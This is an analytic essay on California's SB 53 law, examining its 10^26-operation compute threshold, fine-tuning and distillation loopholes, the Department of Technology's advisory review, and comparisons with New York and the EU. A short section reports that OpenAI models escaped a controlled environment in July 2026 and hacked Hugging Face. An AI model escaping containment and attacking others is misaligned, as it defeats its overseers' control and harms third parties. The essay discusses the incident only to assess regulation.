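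The law does not guarantee a system card for a model below the line. Anthropic could shorten the card, publish it late or leave it out, and the Attorney General could not impose a penalty for a missing transparency report. Readers of a system card also can't tell whether the law required it, because Anthropic hasn't said which models are below the line. However, the law prohibits a large frontier developer from misleading the public about following its framework, so a developer that falsely claimed to have applied it to a smaller model might break the law even though the model itself was exempt.

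### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish cites the incident as an argument against the 10^26 line. According to IT之家, he said the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on this line alone.

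This example is weaker than it looks because a "reporting threshold" can also refer to how serious an incident must be, and SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A break-in that hurts nobody doesn't clearly meet that definition, however much compute went into the model, so a compute threshold of 10^25 might still not have led to a mandatory report.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the incident. If the state wants to learn about break-ins like this one, the definition of an incident needs changing at least as much as the definition of a frontier model.

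### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, instead of training a large model themselves. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether such a company has to count the compute used to train the original model.

His example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and had to count Alibaba's compute as well as its own, it might technically become a frontier developer. Because its revenue is above $500 million, it would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

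Curl thinks the statute seems to require this, because it adds up compute from the initial training and later fine-tuning. He is right that the model would keep its original total. But Airbnb would not have used 10^26 operations itself, so on the plainest reading it would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties.

The two readings lead to very different results, as these invented cases show.

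| Case | Count only the company's own compute | Count everything behind the model |
|---|---|---|
| A travel company with $10 billion in revenue adds 10^23 operations to an open model of 1.5 × 10^26 | No duties | All duties |
| A startup with $50 million in revenue adds 3 × 10^25 operations to an open model of 8 × 10^25 | No duties | Basic duties |

Under the broad reading, the travel company takes on every duty in the law even though it contributed less than 0.1% of the model's total compute. It may also be unable to find out whether it has these duties, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen. A regulator could not be sure of the total either.

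The narrow reading, by contrast, can leave a frontier model with no developer required to report on it. Curl worries that application developers such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could avoid the law by fine-tuning open-weight models, even if the result was at or near the frontier. In the second case, the combined model is a frontier model because its training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but nobody has to publish anything about it because neither the startup nor the original developer used 10^26 operations on it. If the original model was above the line, its developer's report would describe the original, not a version that somebody else had trained to be better at hacking or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

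As a compromise, Curl proposes that the Department of Technology count all the compute behind a model but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, so that the law covers Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He writes that the department can update the definition, but according to the National Law Review, it can only review the definition annually and recommend changes.

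His proposal gives sensible results for the companies he names, but it replaces a number with a judgment about what kind of business a company runs, which he accepts would be ambiguous. A bank with 300 machine learning engineers might reasonably say that AI development was not a substantial part of its business, and outsiders would struggle to dispute that. The startup in the second case would have basic duties, which seems about right for a company that contributed more than a quarter of the compute. A simpler rule, based on how much compute the company itself had added, might achieve most of the same results. SB 1047 used such a rule in its separate test for fine-tuning.

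### Does a student inherit its teacher's compute?

Curl also warns that a developer could train a large teacher model, distill it, and release a student model that has frontier capabilities but falls outside the law.

SB 53's wording suggests that the teacher's compute doesn't count toward a student model's total, because a student with newly trained parameters is not a modified copy of its teacher. But if a developer removed some of the teacher's parameters and retrained the rest to imitate the full model, the result would look much more like a modification, and the teacher's compute would count. Two small models with the same teacher and the same abilities could therefore have different legal status depending on how they were made.

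The best argument for the broad reading is the law's purpose. The Legislature wanted to know about risks from the most advanced systems, and a student that performs like a frontier model poses similar risks. For this reason, Curl thinks the Department of Technology may need to include the teacher's compute, though he concedes that this would blur the boundary between models and that the figures may be hard to trace.

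Counting the teacher model's compute toward the student's total would have a limited effect. If the same company made both models, it is already a frontier developer because of the teacher, and the only change is that the student needs its own transparency report and must be covered in the safety framework. If another company did the distilling, the student might become a frontier model, but that company still would not have used 10^26 operations itself. The law would cover that company only if both distillation and the definition of a developer were read broadly.

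This may matter for the models in Anthropic's disclosure. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 might owe some of its ability to distillation from Mythos 5, which he thinks could be above the 10^26 line. If so, whether Opus 4.8, one of the company's main products, is a frontier model could depend on whether the compute used to train Mythos 5 counts toward its total.

Another option is to cover smaller models by cost. The Reason Foundation notes that New York's RAISE bill, in its 2025 form, also covered some models below 10^26 operations if they cost at least $5 million to build. A cost test avoids adding up the compute used to train a teacher model, but the threshold has to be low. If 10^26 operations cost between $70 million and $100 million, $5 million buys roughly 5 to 7 × 10^24. Clover, the invented model that learned to help with cyberattacks from a larger one, took only 10^24 operations to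 train and would still be exempt.

### Missing models, catching developers

The 10^26 line has failed as a definition of a frontier model, because models below it advanced the frontier in 2026. Anthropic's figures show that the working group's warning about better algorithms came true within about a year of the law taking effect.

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient training keeps more of its models below the current one. The recommendation deserves some credence because it would subject more of Anthropic's own models to the rules, though it would also cover more of its large competitors' models.

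A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover Opus, which used about seven times that much training compute by Nesov's revised estimate. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers could reach the same ability with less than 10^25 operations after about 13 months.

Smaller training runs are also harder to notice from outside. At peak speed, 25,000 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second, a quarter of the level at which Biden's executive order would have required companies to report a cluster. Nesov's revised guess is that an Opus model was trained on hardware equivalent to a cluster of that size. backslashN concludes more broadly that, under international agreements based on monitoring large clusters, dangerous training could take place elsewhere sooner than the agreements' designers assumed.

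The line looks better as a rough way of selecting developers. At least part of SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, even one model above 10^26 operations, and the leading laboratories can easily afford one. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations costing $100 million would be about 1% of that. Much of the money goes on serving customers and running experiments, so the total doesn't reveal the size of any one model. But a company with that budget has good reason to try at least one very large run, and McCandlish himself says compute is still an important foundation of AI research.

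This is close to the use Bommasani and colleagues described, in which compute identifies "entities" for greater scrutiny. But the defense works only if scrutiny of the developer extends to its other models. The July 2025 version of SB 53 extended it to them. The enacted law, however, probably selects Anthropic correctly and then exempts most of the models the company released in 2026.

The 10^26 line may miss companies just behind the leaders. Nesov guesses that improvements that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company with the same methods could now match it with about 10^26, right at the line, and another improvement of that size would cut that to about 3 × 10^25. Such a company might have billions of dollars in revenue and never need a training run large enough to make it a frontier developer.

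*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53's first year, came out less than a month before Anthropic's disclosure. It described the choice of which companies the law should cover as one of the early design decisions that would shape California's approach for years. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, had also been a lead writer of the California report.

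## Who can change the SB 53 threshold, and by what criteria?

Only the Legislature can change the 10^26 threshold, by passing another bill. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must send its first report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature doesn't have to act on it.

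Bommasani and colleagues asked for mechanisms to change both the value of a threshold and the metric itself. The Department can advise on both. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the Department could go beyond compute and revenue and recommend criteria based on "model capabilities or other relevant factors". But the Department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature could already amend the law without its advice. Section 22757.14 gives lawmakers a yearly occasion to do so and a document to debate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) therefore overstates the Department's role when it describes "broader regulatory authority" than New York's RAISE Act provides.

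### From binding rules to advice

Earlier proposals gave state officials more power to change the definitions. SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations every year from 2027 updating the definition of a covered model, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the committee's July analysis. Wiener removed that power in September, and the committee listed the removal among the changes he made to address opponents' concerns.

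A reasonable objection to the July arrangement was that the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would also have decided who was covered. Lawmakers could have met this objection by giving the power to another agency. They were willing to delegate elsewhere in the law, which lets the Office of Emergency Services decide by regulation which federal rules qualify as equivalent to California's incident reporting rules.

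Leaving the decision to the Legislature costs time. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. If the Department recommends a new threshold at the end of 2026 and the Legislature adopts it during 2027, the change would normally apply from 1 January 2028. The Department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, 19 months before that date. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability falls in 19 months by a factor of

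6^(19/12) ≈ 17

A capability that required 10^26 operations when the consultation closed would require about 5.9 × 10^24 when the new threshold took effect, or about 1.8 × 10^25 at the slower threefold rate. At either rate, a threshold chosen to match the evidence of mid-2026 would be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

The Legislature can act faster by adding an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. SB 53 passed with 59 and 29 votes, so a fast amendment is possible, although some legislators who accepted a narrow law might not vote to widen it.

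### The frontier as the target

Under Section 22757.14, "frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers of frontier models who are "themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

These purposes give the Department a strong reason to recommend a change. If models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier in 2026, as Anthropic's disclosure shows, the first definition now misses models it was meant to cover. Under the third purpose, the Department could also recommend counting money raised or spent on training in addition to revenue. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and little revenue is well resourced in the ordinary sense.

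The same purposes rule out some changes that a safety law might need. Clover, the hypothetical small model that learned from a larger one how to help with cyberattacks, is dangerous but not at the frontier. A definition that included it would go beyond the stated purpose of "frontier model", even if the Department had conclusive evidence of the danger. The Legislature left such models to future legislation.

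Early commentators disagreed about whether the definitions would come to cover too few models or too many. The Carnegie Endowment presented the yearly report as a response to the possibility that more efficient training would let risky models fall below the threshold. Its example was DeepSeek's latest models, which the law did not cover even though federal testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, instead describes the review as a guard against "scope creep", because cheaper computing would push more and more models over the threshold.

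Both problems can occur at once, and no single compute threshold solves them. Suppose the Legislature lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations to include an efficient model trained with 7 × 10^25. The law would then also cover a less efficient company's model trained with 8 × 10^25, even if that model was two years behind the frontier. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the second model would also exclude the first. To identify frontier models reliably, a definition would have to consider what they can do.

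### Do the criteria favor compute?

The Department must consider five things when making recommendations. Two are thresholds used elsewhere and comments from interested groups. The other three closely follow the practical criteria in the California report.

| Criterion in the report | Instruction in section 22757.14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Determination time | Consider whether people can tell before they begin "to train or deploy" a model that the law will cover them; aim for earlier answers | "Or deploy" leaves room for facts that emerge between training and release |
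| Measurability | Consider how complex it is to tell whether the law covers a person or model; aim for simpler answers | Agreement on the method of measurement is not mentioned |
| External verifiability | Aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify | None of substance |

The first instruction favors compute over evaluations, and evaluations over downstream impact. A threshold based on the number of users could satisfy it only if the duties began some time after release, for example with the developer's next model.

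Compute also does better than testing on simplicity, at least for a company that trains its own model from scratch. It does worse on verifiability, because outsiders with access to a model can repeat a test but usually can't check a training run. The Department could suggest that developers publish their compute, but its task under section 22757.14 is only to recommend changes to definitions.

On balance the criteria favor compute, mainly because they don't include closeness to risk, the criterion that capability tests meet best. Arnold and Bernardo had urged the working group to add it. But that doesn't settle the choice, because the Department only has to "take into account" the criteria, the statute assigns them no weights, and the preferences for early and simple answers apply only "if possible". The definitions are meant to identify models at the frontier, so the Department could reasonably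 decide that a simple, early measure that misses those models is worse than a slower one that finds them.

It could also recommend combining the compute threshold with a capability test. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would be covered from the start of training, as now. A smaller model would be covered only if an independent test showed that it performed about as well as models above the threshold. Developers of very large models would still know in advance that the law applied to them, and only developers of unusually capable smaller models would face uncertainty.

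California is starting to build the institutions such a test would need. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, sets up a voluntary system in which state-approved organizations can assess AI models. Moses reports that the criteria for approving them are due on 1 May 2027, too late for the Department's first report but in time for its second. A separate law will require AI auditors to register from 2029.

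Newsom's administration wants more than a voluntary system. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a report by the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology. The agency recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, and a power to order dangerous models shut down. If lawmakers required tests during training, results would arrive earlier, which would weaken the timing objection to an evaluation threshold. Standards for every AI company would make the threshold less important for basic duties, but the state would still need to decide which "powerful" models deserve the closest oversight.

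### The 2026 consultation

The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form with a field for each of the three definitions and one for other comments. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organization, and the Department offered information sessions on how to comment. It said it would review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026.

The Department's privacy notice allows it to publish every response with the sender's name. Its consultation page showed no responses in May, while the form was still open. A state register of required reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of August 2026. The deadline was still more than four months away, so this didn't indicate a delay, and the Department could have filed since.

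The form also told respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information, which is sensible for comments that may become public. But the most useful evidence about the 10^26 threshold is how much compute was used to train current models, and most leading developers keep that secret. Section 22757.14 gives the Department no power to demand those figures. Academics could send estimates and developers could send opinions about the threshold, but the Department still wouldn't know how many leading models were above it.

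Anthropic disclosed some of this evidence on 4 December, six months after the form closed and four weeks before the deadline. The Department may still use it, because its duty to assess "recent evidence and developments" isn't limited to what people submitted.

Evidence from the law's other provisions may also arrive too late for the first report. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports, both starting on 1 January 2027, the day the Department's recommendations are due. The committee noted that the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with other state departments, so the Department could see some of them earlier. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but little of that evidence can inform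 the definitions before the second yearly review.

### If Congress writes a definition

The Department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance. If a federal law or regulation, and not just guidance, adopts a definition, the Department's recommendations must "align" with it as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

No federal definition appears to be in force now that Trump has revoked Biden's executive order. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, reports that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add one. Until Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the Department has no federal standard to align with.

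The exception for the Act's purposes could matter a great deal if Congress set a high threshold, such as 10^27 operations. One outside guess puts Anthropic's Fable 5.0 at 3 × 10^26. If that is right, copying the federal number would remove a leading model from California's law, and the Department could argue that this was inconsistent with a definition meant to cover models at the frontier. A federal threshold of 10^25 would be easier to accept on those grounds, although it would cover more models behind the frontier.

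The alignment duty applies only to the Department's advice. The Legislature could reject a recommendation to copy a federal definition, unless Congress barred states from regulating the subject. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has less legal weight in California than a federal definition. The committee expected the Department to consider standards from international bodies and other jurisdictions, but nothing requires the Department's recommendations to match them.

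### Predictable updating

Arnold and Bernardo had told the working group that updating was "perhaps the most important element" of an AI policy. They saw three obstacles. Companies fear large, sudden changes that upset their plans. Legislators fear that an agency will stretch a law far beyond its original purpose, for instance by using rules on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots, or by covering at least a hundred times as many models. State agencies may lack the knowledge or staff to choose a good definition.

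Their six remedies are close to a checklist for section 22757.14, which adopts about half of them.

| Proposal | In SB 53? |
|---|---|
| State the purpose of each definition, to limit future changes | Yes |
| Specify the data, criteria and public input to consider | Partly; criteria and input, but no access to developers' data |
| Review at predictable intervals, with set procedures and timelines | Partly; yearly advice, but no timetable for a decision |
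| Choose a competent body with access to experts | Doubtful; the Department's usual work includes overseeing state technology projects, and the section creates no expert panel |
| Provide capacity for regular reviews and for quick updates between them | No |
| Give notice and a chance to comment | Yes, through the consultation |

Most of what SB 53 adopted protects against overreach. Since the Department can only advise, the Legislature can already reject any recommendation that overreaches, and the purpose clauses mainly narrow the advice it receives. The clauses would be most useful if the Department could make binding changes, because they would then stop it from extending the law to ordinary chatbots.

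One of Arnold and Bernardo's sample clauses would have been more useful for a safety law. It would let updates cover models that are the most advanced "in at least one domain" or that materially and substantially increase a specified risk. Clover might qualify under the second condition, and a specialized biological tool might qualify under either if the law no longer required a foundation model.

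Arnold and Bernardo also suggest limiting the range of possible updates. The Legislature could, for instance, let the Department set the compute threshold by regulation anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, with six months' notice. Companies would know the lowest possible threshold in advance, and the Department couldn't extend the law to small laboratories. At the sixfold rate of progress, a capability that took 10^26 operations would need fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months, so lawmakers would still have to revisit the limits regularly. Between those revisions, the Department could adjust the threshold without a bill, which current law doesn't allow.

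### New York and the European Union

Every change to New York's RAISE Act needs a bill. The committee observed that the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no counterpart to California's yearly review. That version also had a $100 million test of computing costs and covered some distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

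A legislature can therefore replace a metric within a year when it has a reason to. New York's reason seems to have been consistency with California, and the change removed a provision meant to address a known weakness of training compute. The change also makes California's next decision more important. If California lowers its threshold to 10^25 operations and New York does nothing, a developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered in California but exempt in New York.

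The EU gives its regulator much more power. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. This is a binding rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can use the same procedure to update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it applies when it designates individual models.

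The EU procedure is much closer to what Bommasani and colleagues asked for than anything in SB 53. It also addresses the fear of overreach differently. A new threshold takes effect in the EU if Parliament and the Council do nothing, whereas California requires the Legislature to approve one.
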